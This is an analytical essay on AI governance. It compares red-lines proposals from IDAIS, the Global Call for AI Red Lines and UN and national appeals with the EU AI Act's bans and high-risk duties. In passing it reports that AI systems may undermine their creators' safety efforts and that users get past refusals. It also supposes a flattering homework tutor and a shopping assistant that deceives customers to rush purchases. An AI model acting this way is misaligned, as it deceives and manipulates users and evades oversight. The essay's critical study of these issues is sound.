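Suppose a company trains three successive versions of a general-purpose model, and each version powers the medicines chatbot and makes the same double-dose error. Suppose also that regulators set the early-warning threshold for biological weapons at the point where a model can guide a novice through some of the laboratory work. This threshold is only an illustration, since the Venice signatories did not specify a level.

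The first version can recite textbook virology but can't guide anyone through an experiment. The company tests it for concerning capabilities, outside auditors confirm the results, and the company releases it without anyone being required to look for dosing errors.

The second version can guide a novice through several steps, which puts it above the threshold, so the company now needs a safety case. The company might argue that it removed dangerous material from the training data, that the model refuses harmful requests, and that only users with verified identities can access its full biological knowledge. Independent experts may have to approve the argument before release. Afterwards, the company must monitor the model in use, which might well reveal the dosing error, but the scheme doesn't require the company to correct it.

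The third version can guide a novice through the design of an entire weapon, and users keep finding ways past its refusals. The company cannot show that this version won't cross the red line on weapons, so it is not allowed to release the model. If a copy has already leaked, the contingency plans apply.

The patients face the same error in both versions. They get some indirect protection from the second, but only because that model happens to have more virology knowledge. An ALARP duty would have required any cheap fix in the first version.

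### From Oxford to London

The earliest statement, IDAIS (2023), came from a meeting near Oxford and was in some ways the broadest. It listed no specific red lines, and recommended only that governments define some and require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Most of its other demands did not depend on red lines. Developers of frontier models would have to give the authorities comprehensive risk assessments, their risk-management policies and predictions of how their systems would behave. Independent auditors would examine information security and model safety. The signatories also named misinformation as a present danger, and warned that even AI systems that worked as their designers intended could destabilise institutions.

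The Oxford statement's call for "comprehensive" risk assessment supports the reply better than anything in the Beijing statement, because such an assessment could include the dosing error. But it is a duty to disclose risks, with no explicit duty to reduce them. The demand that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety also comes from the Oxford statement. The Beijing statement repeats it, but most of what it adds supports the five red lines.

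The Shanghai statement of July 2025 did little to widen the scope again. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories called for mandatory safety evaluations with monitoring before and after deployment, "Global Verifiable Red Lines" under an international coordinating body, and systems designed to be safe from the outset. Safe design could prevent harms that no red line covers. But Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes this demand as a call for investment in research, so it would impose nothing on products already on sale. Concordia AI also found that much of the text repeated earlier statements. The main change was greater urgency, with the signatories now saying that systems already undermined their creators' safety efforts.

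The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has no list of red lines. It deals with cyberattacks and biological misuse. For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to set these thresholds in a "legal compact" so that they no longer depended on voluntary promises alone. The delay could be temporary and would give defenders time to repair vulnerabilities. Developers would also verify the identity of people using the most capable models.

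The London measures manage a dangerous capability that the Beijing line, read strictly, would have forbidden. In the 2024 Beijing text, the scientists said that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later they reported that some frontier systems could execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and they asked for controlled access. They did not say whether any system had crossed their earlier line, and that line might not cover operations that a person directs.

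Some of these measures would also reduce harm regardless of which model an attacker used. Governments would strengthen hospitals' and power grids' defences, make screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory, and invest in air filtration and disease surveillance. The signatories called their cyber measures "illustrative steps in a continuous process of defensive improvement", which is closer to the British duty to keep reducing risk than anything in the earlier statements. But these duties would fall largely on governments and infrastructure operators, while the requirements for AI developers would still be tiered. The signatories proposed graded oversight of biological capabilities, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and early access for authorities to systems with potentially high-consequence capabilities. They did not propose basic precautions for the least dangerous models, although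 biosafety rules set them for even the least dangerous microbes.

Apart from the red lines, the statements' demands became more detailed between 2023 and 2026 but covered a narrower range of harms. The Oxford statement called for governments to see developers' full risk assessments. The London statement called for much more specific action, some of it legally binding, against two kinds of attack. Neither called for a general duty to find and reduce ordinary harms.

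### Whether any government adopted the demands

No government appears to have adopted a demand from IDAIS. Officials have shown interest, but this doesn't commit their governments to anything. The organisers say that senior Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm for the Beijing statement, and a news item, Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, describes their presence at the meeting as "tacit official endorsement". Concordia AI counts British government officials among the Beijing signatories, although the organisers' own list gives nobody that affiliation. An assistant chief executive of Singapore's media regulator signed in Venice.

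Some official measures resemble the demands but have other origins. In May 2024, more than three months before the Venice meeting, the United Kingdom and 26 other countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to DataGuidance's *Countries agree to develop AI risk assessment thresholds* (2024). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes President Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. These aims are general and don't show that China took them from the scientists.

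The closest thing to the international body proposed in Venice is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The European Office of Cyprus's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* traces the network to a May 2024 agreement. Its founding participants included the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, but not China. The network's mission is research, testing and guidance, whereas the Venice signatories wanted their body to ensure that states adopted minimum safety measures, and eventually to help enforce them.

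## What the Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for besides prohibitions

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has much broader support than IDAIS. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed it by July 2026, according to the campaign's French page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*. The signatories include all four scientists who convened the first IDAIS meeting. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI organise the campaign.

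Almost everything the campaign asks for besides prohibitions comes from material that nobody signed. The signatories endorsed a call of fewer than 200 words. The organisers separately published much longer answers to common questions, noting that these may not match every signatory's views, and held workshops with invited experts.

### The call that people signed

The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns of dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations. The only remedy it proposes is an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and it doesn't name any of the lines. It is hard to see what prohibition would prevent mass unemployment, because that would result from thousands of employers each using AI in ways that are individually acceptable.

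One sentence in the Global Call might be read as a request for more than prohibitions. The signatories want the red lines to "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director and a lead organiser, counts the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice among these frameworks, and both contain duties on systems that are not banned. But the sentence ends with a call for "shared thresholds", and Segerie says one way to get them is to harmonise the levels of risk that different companies already call unacceptable. On that reading, the signatories want to make existing limits uniform and enforceable, without extending the duties on systems that stay within those limits.

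The French version of the Call is slightly looser than the English. It refers to strengthening the frameworks and commitments, and to common rules instead of common thresholds. It also asks for a "political" agreement, a word that isn't in the English version. A political agreement would be easier to reach than a treaty but harder to enforce.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines' launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), asks governments to prohibit specific uses and behaviours and to enforce those prohibitions. It mentions recent cases of delusion and suicide linked to AI as early signs of greater dangers, but proposes no separate duty to prevent such cases.

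### What the organisers' answers add

As they stood in late July 2026, the answers went into much more detail about enforcement. The Global Call's organisers wanted national regulators to license advanced AI systems, carry out mandatory safety audits and impose severe penalties. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), could write common auditing methods and check that systems from any company or country stayed within the red lines.

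These measures mostly serve to enforce the red lines. The verification body would check only whether the red lines are being followed. Licensing could cover other risks, because a regulator that can refuse a licence can also attach conditions to it, as Britain's nuclear inspectors did. For example, a licensing authority could require a company to fix dosing errors before selling a medicines chatbot. But the organisers present licences and audits as how each country would put the international agreement into domestic law, so the conditions they have in mind are presumably those of the agreement.

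The clearest duty for AI systems that would still be permitted concerns children. The organisers' examples of possible red lines include bans on using AI to generate child sexual abuse material and on AI that facilitates hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. They add that all child-facing systems should undergo a child-rights impact assessment before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, because harms to children are cumulative and may not be visible at once.

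An AI homework tutor might praise every answer and suggest one more exercise whenever a child tries to log off. No single message would be forbidden, so a test for banned content would find nothing. Any harm would come from months of lost sleep and unearned praise. An impact assessment could anticipate that harm and monitoring could detect it, and both would be worth having even without the two bans.

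The organisers say that developers must look for such harms, but not that they must reduce them. The duty also covers only children, although the reason for it applies to adults too. A lonely adult who talks to a chatbot every night may also come to harm gradually, without any single exchange causing it.

The organisers added the passage after the launch. In autumn 2025 their list had eight examples of possible red lines, and none dealt specifically with children. By 27 July 2026 it had ten, with new entries on children's safety and on mass persuasion by AI that outperforms human experts. The passage probably comes from a December 2025 workshop, where participants recommended the same assessments and monitoring, also partly because the harm is cumulative. When the first people signed at the launch, the campaign's examples therefore included no duty to assess or monitor this harm, and the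 call itself still doesn't.

The organisers also use precedents selectively. They cite the EU AI Act for its tier of banned practices but don't mention its requirements for high-risk systems, which would have been better evidence that red lines can sit within wider risk management. They do cite the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which they describe as binding rules to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

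### The case for a narrow treaty

In the answers, the organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They use the phrase to explain why agreement is possible, though critics could quote it against them because it normally describes a standard so low that nobody objects to it. Even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders, and a government that accepts the minimum can still do more at home.

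It is harder to defend a later sentence, in which the organisers recommend red lines as the most practical way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". If "safe" means anything the red lines don't prohibit, they have made the inference that critics accuse them of inviting. They may mean something stricter, but apart from the passage on children they give little indication of what.

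The treaty plan in the Global Call for AI Red Lines doesn't set its prohibitions within wider risk management either. The Call says any future treaty should have three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee implementation. Verification and oversight both depend on the list of prohibitions. The pillars don't include the duties on child-facing systems.

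Segerie defended this narrow focus in online replies to critics in autumn 2025. He argued that states are most likely to accept a policy of preventing the worst outcomes, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed during the Cold War. Leading AI companies had also accepted the principle at the 2024 Seoul summit, when they promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. He wants "hard rules" and thinks it isn't enough to ask companies only to run some evaluations.

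The call names no specific red lines, again because its organisers wanted a broad coalition. Segerie said that including even one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", because the core team was unsure of the wording and he thought some versions would do more harm than good. The organisers also left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most heads of state. Diplomats would negotiate the lines, and a technical body would define them precisely and update the definitions as the science changed.

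A treaty could sensibly cover the red lines and leave wider duties to national and European law. The organisers want a treaty partly to stop companies from moving to countries with laxer rules, and that matters most for dangers that cross borders. A model that helps someone make a pathogen in one country endangers every other country, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice about medicines mainly harms its users, whose own government can regulate its sale. Segerie distinguishes the agreement he wants from regulation by a single state such as California, and says that it should be compatible with frameworks like the AI Act.

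The argument still has two weaknesses. One is that the organisers cite broader agreements as precedents. They praise the High Seas Treaty as a comprehensive set of conservation regulations, and the Montreal Protocol for phasing out substances that damage the ozone layer. Rival states can evidently agree on more than prohibitions, at least in some fields.

The other weakness is in Segerie's comparison with nuclear plants and aircraft. A critic had complained that AI has no natural place to draw a line. Segerie replied that these industries don't have one either, so they choose a figure, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He wrote that someone could add or remove a zero, as long as there was a threshold. This answers the complaint well, but he borrows only the limit from nuclear regulation and leaves out the ALARP duty to keep reducing risk below that limit.

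### What the experts in London recommended

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an annual conference, met in London in 2025 and held a closed session on red lines on 4 December. The session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff of governments, AI companies, the OECD and UNESCO. They worked in small groups to identify unacceptable risks and discuss how to enforce limits on them.

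The organisers transcribed and anonymised the discussions, then analysed them with help from a software platform. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which reports the results, is useful evidence of what supporters have in mind but weak evidence of how many agree. The Future Society co-organises the Global Call and helped choose the participants. The paper describes its specific recommendations as ideas that "gathered notable support", without full consensus, and does not say how many participants backed each one. The non-attribution rule also means readers cannot tell whether a given proposal came from a regulator or a campaigner.

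However, the recommendations are much broader than the campaign's three pillars. The table sorts the main ones by what would remain of them without red lines.

| Recommendation | What remains without red lines |
|---|---|
| Child-rights impact assessments and independent audits before a child-facing system goes on sale | All of it |
| Continuous monitoring of high-risk systems, with incident reports and periodic outside checks | All of it |
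| A right to challenge AI-influenced decisions that materially affect a person's life | All of it |
| Licensed private certifiers who check models against risk levels set by governments | Most of it, if the levels cover ordinary harms |
| Independent evaluation of models before release | The access, though someone would have to decide what to test for |
| Disclosure of large AI workloads and logging by computing providers | Some of it: regulators would still learn who is training what |
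| Enforcement of companies' own safety frameworks | Whatever those frameworks require short of their limits |
| Studies of how far AI increases people's power to manipulate others | Little |
| Safety cases triggered by set levels of capability | Nothing |
| Use of the courts to apply existing weapons treaties to AI | Nothing |

The monitoring proposal would help users of ordinary products the most. Participants wanted it for systems with many users, whatever their capabilities, because a model's behaviour can change after release. They proposed tracking a system's real-world performance and having outsiders give it regular "health checks". If the medicines chatbot were popular enough, such a check could well uncover the double-dose error. Participants also compared the rules they wanted for child-facing systems to those for pharmaceuticals, which companies must show are safe before selling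 them.

The proposal for private certifiers is more ambitious. Governments would set acceptable levels of risk, licensed organisations would check models against them, and a developer whose models failed could lose its licence to operate. Since the levels could cover any kind of harm, the scheme might address harms much less serious than those the red lines prohibit. The familiar drawback is that a developer that met the levels would receive a seal of approval and have no duty to improve further. Participants hoped that competition for the seal would raise standards, which is possible where customers can tell the difference.

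Some supporters of the Call listed the right to challenge a decision as a red line, although it sets a condition on the use of AI and doesn't forbid any use outright. An authority could still use AI to help decide asylum claims or welfare payments, provided that applicants had a real way to contest the result. These supporters evidently use "red line" for any requirement they regard as essential, so the term can cover more than a critic would expect. This looser usage also makes it less clear what governments would be agreeing to.

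Some of the wider proposals dropped out as the campaign looked for common ground. The organisers say that the same six areas of risk came up in all six workshops: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The London participants had also raised two areas that are not among the six: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice, which includes the right to challenge decisions. A list of what every group mentions leaves out concerns that only some groups raise, even if nobody intends to exclude them.

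The participants disagreed with the campaign's timetable, or at least doubted it. Less than three months after the launch, they broadly agreed that gradual progress was more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could write safeguards into public procurement, financing and industry-specific rules, and coordinate their enforcement of data-protection, consumer and competition law. These laws already apply to companies whose products are nowhere near a red line, so this gradual approach would be more likely than a treaty to connect the prohibitions to wider duties.

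But participants also widely agreed that lasting arrangements for verification, standards and enforcement could come only after the red lines and some basic commitments were in place. The OECD.AI article proposed a similar order. This order does not address the critics' worry about the period before those arrangements exist. Many participants shared a version of that worry, warning that red lines without technical verification could become purely symbolic.

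### What governments had endorsed by late November 2026

Under the organisers' plan, states could endorse a first set of red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could summarise an agreed set in July. The G7 was another possible venue, since France held the presidency and had made AI safety a priority. The organisers hoped that by the end of the year the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or ministers would issue a joint statement launching talks on a binding treaty.

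Supporters were still pressing for the red lines in July. Days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva, the campaign group Global Partners Digital said in *Drawing the Line* (2026) that it would call there for prohibitions on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. It also recalled its warning after the India summit that AI governance was "drifting into a void".

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an intergovernmental appeal that took a different approach, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it when Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) described its contents. They wanted developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate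 standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members explore an institution to set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models reached certain capabilities. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

None of these demands is a prohibition. The capability thresholds come closest, but reaching one would lead only to a meeting. Testing and incident reporting don't depend on any list of forbidden behaviours. The leaders thus asked for several of the wider measures but no red lines. They limited most of the measures to the most advanced models, and asked developers to assess risks without specifying how far to reduce them.

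The appeal is also soft law. It creates no agency or testing regime and leaves the thresholds undefined. Thirty-two states and the European Commission had signed by November, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Matthias Spielkamp of the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global accord would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that European and American authorities could act at once by enforcing existing AI and computer-crime laws and holding developers liable. His criticism applies equally to a treaty on red lines.

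French President Emmanuel Macron has promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security. By late November, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. The IDAIS scientists had proposed a similar sanction in Beijing.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include common safety measures, agreed approaches to testing, minimum transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models (UA.News, *Генсек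 ООН Гутерреш закликав обговорити глобальні правила безпеки ШІ*).

This is the wider system that proponents of red lines refer to, at least by name, and some of the discussion in Bridgetown concerned harms much less severe than those a red line would cover. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, pointed out that models work less well, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI developers to pay if one of their agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Such liability would give developers a reason to prevent damage even if the behaviour that caused it was not banned.

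But the framework would not bind anyone. Before the summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described it as a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Many countries have little to build on, and Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams while low-income countries have six. This gap is also a problem for a narrow treaty that leaves everything else to national law, because the countries least able to enforce wider duties would depend on them as much as other countries do.

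According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the closing declaration in Bridgetown was a political appeal, and there was no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing. Just over five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, neither the Bridgetown appeal nor the Finnish and Norwegian one had led to negotiations on a red-lines treaty.

A year into the campaign for prohibitions, dozens of governments endorsed testing, standards and incident reporting. This is weak evidence against the claim that red lines draw attention away from other measures. It is weak because the governments had not yet agreed on a general list of prohibitions, which might have satisfied them without those measures.

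The most specific red line on the UN's agenda has also been delayed. In September 2025, Guterres asked the Security Council for a legally binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that operate without human control. At the Bridgetown summit, he repeated his support for a ban, though military AI was not on the programme. Shortly before the summit, governments had extended their Geneva talks on these weapons until 2028.

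## Where the EU AI Act's bans end and its high-risk duties begin

The EU AI Act contains the bans that the Global Call's organisers cite, and it also has rules for systems that stay legal. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, and all of these rules are legally binding. The Act is a good model for red lines within wider risk management if a practice that falls just outside a ban still carries substantial duties. If such a practice carries almost no duties, the critics' objection has some merit.

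### How the Act classifies a system

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which it regulates by capability, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains. For any other system, a company can work through the Act in this order:

1. Article 5 lists prohibited practices. Nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU for one of them.
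2. Article 6 defines high-risk systems. Companies may sell these only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight.
3. Article 50 contains transparency duties. A chatbot's maker must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, for example, and generated images need a machine-readable mark. High-risk systems can have these duties too.
4. Anything else falls under general law and whatever voluntary codes the company chooses to follow.

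Fry's *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes the lowest tier as "left unregulated". This is nearly right, but one duty applies to everyone who provides or professionally uses an AI system. The July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), weakened that duty. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The amendments also let makers of ordinary AI systems process sensitive personal data to look for bias where strictly necessary, but state that this creates no obligation to look.

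A system can become high-risk through either of two annexes. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. In July legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance counts software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component, because a failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide. Most smart-home appliances do not qualify, since a failure would only cause discomfort or a higher energy bill.

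Annex III covers particular uses in eight areas, which the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Being used in one of these areas doesn't by itself make software high-risk. For example, software that marks school exams is high-risk, but software that plans the school canteen's menus isn't.

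The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* states that classification starts from the purpose the provider specifies. This gives providers considerable influence over their own duties. Under the draft guidance, however, a provider can't avoid the high-risk duties with a disclaimer or a narrow description if people will realistically use the system for a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and takes on the provider's duties, if it uses a general-purpose tool for a purpose such as sifting CVs.

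Whether the medicines chatbot counts as high-risk can depend on its stated purpose. If the company sells it to advise patients on their doses, medical-device law will probably require an outside assessment, which makes the chatbot high-risk. A general assistant that people happen to ask about medicines could make the same double-dose error, but it is harder to classify. Annex III has no entry for everyday health advice, and the maker can say that it never intended the assistant as a medical device.

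The guidance on these questions is still provisional. The European Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national regulators will probably follow the Commission.

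### What it takes to fall under a ban

Most of the bans in Article 5 have several conditions, and a practice must meet all of them. The German regulator's page, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, breaks the ban on harmful manipulation into four:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
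- The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
- The practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

"Material distortion" here means that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, just after the original bans took effect, discuss distortion and significant harm under separate headings. A regulator therefore has to establish both that the system was meant to distort people's behaviour or had that effect, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to.

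Article 5 imposes no lesser duty on a practice that meets only three of the four conditions. Such a practice is high-risk only if Annex I or Annex III covers it.

### Matched pairs

Legislators wrote several entries in Annex III to cover what the bans leave out. The table compares banned practices with the most similar practices the Act permits.

| Banned | Closest permitted practice | Where the permitted practice lands |
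|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Inferring customers' emotions from their faces or voices | High-risk, with a duty to inform the customers |
| Police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions | Identifying people afterwards from recorded footage | High-risk |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime | Generally high-risk |
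| Social scoring that leads to unrelated or disproportionate penalties | Scoring a person's creditworthiness from financial records | High-risk |

#### Emotion inference

Under the EU AI Act, a call centre may not use software to detect signs of anger in its staff's voices. It may use the same software on customers, but the software is then classed as high-risk. These rules at least partly address Marda and Jakubowska's complaint that the draft Act rated the technology as low risk, but not their objection that it doesn't work.

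The Act defines an emotion recognition system by its use of biometric data. Software that looks for anger in customers' typed messages therefore falls outside the definition, and usually outside the high-risk tier. If a call centre used it to evaluate its staff, it would be high-risk under a different entry, which covers monitoring workers.

#### Remote biometric identification

In real-time identification, the police capture faces, compare them with a database and identify people without significant delay. The definition includes short delays, so that the police can't evade the ban by pausing briefly. The exceptions allow the police to use real-time identification to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent a serious threat to life or a terrorist attack, and find suspects in serious crimes. Each use needs authorisation, and the system is still high-risk.

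Searching recorded footage isn't banned, although it could reveal as much as live scanning about who attended a protest. But the police generally need authorisation to search for a particular suspect and may not use the technology in an untargeted way. When the Act was a draft, some groups called for a ban that included recorded footage and users other than the police, according to the Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. A supermarket that scans shoppers' faces in real time is outside the ban because it isn't enforcing the law on the state's behalf, but its system is high-risk.

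#### Crime prediction

The word "solely" limits the ban. A police force may not use AI to score residents' likelihood of committing burglary based solely on details such as their age, address and debts. If a witness has placed one of them at the scene, officers may use AI to help assess that person's involvement, because their assessment already rests on an objective fact. If no evidence links a person to a crime, an officer's approval of the score would not be enough to avoid the ban.

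The case is harder if the police force adds past convictions to its scores. Annex III covers predictions that do not rest solely on profiling, so the force could argue that its system is now high-risk rather than banned. But a conviction record can itself be part of a profile, in which case the system would still rest solely on profiling and remain banned.

#### Social and credit scoring

The ban on social scoring applies when a score based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics over a period of time leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. It doesn't stop a lender from refusing a loan because the applicant has repeatedly failed to repay others, but it may well apply if the lender marks applicants down for their political posts, even if the result is called a credit score.

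The draft ban applied only to public authorities. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung article reports that campaigners wanted it to cover private organisations too, and the final ban does. However, the high-risk entry for credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's software could therefore wrongly flag a customer for fraud and cause their account to be frozen without being high-risk under that entry.

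#### Bans without a counterpart

Article 5 now bans ten practices. Four have close counterparts in Annex III: emotion inference, remote identification, crime prediction, and the biometric sorting of people by sensitive traits such as race or religion. Social scoring has partial counterparts in credit, insurance and public benefits. The other five have no direct counterpart: harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the two bans that legislators added in 2026. The Act supports the proponents' reply much better for policing and biometrics than for these five.

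### The exemption for minor tasks

A system with a use listed in Annex III can still leave the high-risk tier under Article 6(3), if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* sets out the four kinds of task that can qualify, and a system needs to fit only one of them:

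- a narrow procedural task, such as putting job applications into a standard format;
- an improvement to work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a report;
- a check for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, that doesn't replace or influence the human assessment;
- preparation for an assessment, such as translating documents.

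A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance therefore stays high-risk even if a manager makes every final decision. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance company A-LIGN told ITPro that this "matters enormously" for recruitment and credit.

The maker decides whether its system is exempt from the high-risk duties. If it claims the exemption, it must document its assessment before sale, register the system in an EU database, and show regulators the assessment if they ask. The July amendments kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

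"Preparation" could be read broadly. Suppose an immigration office uses AI to summarise asylum claims, and a summary leaves out the arrest that explains why the applicant fled. The officer makes the decision but may never read about the arrest. The maker could call the summary preparatory, while a regulator could reply that it materially influences the outcome and so fails the underlying test. Registration would at least let the regulator know that the system exists, but the Act doesn't require this record for systems outside Annex III.

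### A manipulative app that misses the ban

Suppose a clothing retailer adds an AI assistant to its shopping app. The assistant works out from past purchases that a customer buys most impulsively late at night. It then messages them at that hour to say an offer ends in ten minutes, though the offer will still be there tomorrow. A typical customer spends €15 a month on clothes they would not otherwise have bought.

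The messages are deceptive and distort customers' decisions, but the ban also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The retailer will say that €15 a month isn't significant. A regulator could answer that harm to groups counts, and cite a recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, under which harm may accumulate over time. With a million customers, the total would be €180 million a year. The Act gives no figure for significant harm, so either side could win. If the retailer wins, Article 5 no longer applies to the app.

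The app isn't high-risk either. It isn't a product covered by Annex I, and selling clothes isn't an essential service under Annex III. The assistant profiles its customers, but profiling only prevents systems already listed in Annex III from being exempted. The app would become high-risk as an emotion recognition system if it read customers' moods from their faces through the phone's camera, but not if it guessed them from when they shop.

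Only the Act's transparency duties remain. The assistant's provider, which may be the retailer or its software supplier, must ensure that customers know they are dealing with AI and that generated content carries a machine-readable mark. Under the Act, the retailer may then keep sending the messages. The Act does not require it to find out whether some customers are buying compulsively, or to stop sending them offers after midnight. A finding of significant harm would have exposed it to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

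This version of the app does break general law, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to rush a customer. If the retailer made the deadlines real but kept the timing, every message would be true, although the assistant would still send it when the customer is least able to resist. That version would be close to unregulated. A consumer authority could try the directive's broader rules against undue influence, but it would have to argue the case instead of pointing to a listed offence.

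The Heinrich Böll Stiftung article had already questioned whether the draft ban would reach social media that companies deliberately make addictive, and suggested that the drafters more likely had in mind designs that trick people. The final wording can cover financial as well as physical and psychological harm, which helps a regulator pursuing the retailer, but it still offers little against designs that wear people down without deceiving them.

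### The bans added in 2026

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The second ban is aimed mainly at "nudification" apps, which alter photographs to make people appear naked. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch supported such a ban. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that existing rules such as the Digital Services Act mainly dealt with how these images spread on platforms. The new ban covers the tools that make them.

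Users break these bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Companies may not supply a system intended to make it. More unusually, they also may not supply a general image generator if forbidden images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, the system can produce them without significant modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

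This part of the ban is largely behaviour-based and includes a duty of care. According to the recitals in the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The standard rises as the state of the art improves, much as British employers have to keep up with good practice. This part of the ban is still a guarding measure, though, because the company has to reduce only the risk of the forbidden images.

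These bans have precise limits, and a practice just outside them can again face far fewer restrictions. For example, the ban on intimate images applies only to realistic ones, so it doesn't cover an app that makes cartoonish sexual pictures of an adult colleague. No entry in Annex III covers the app either. The victim would have to rely on national law, such as rules on harassment or the right to one's image, and the recitals expressly preserve such remedies.

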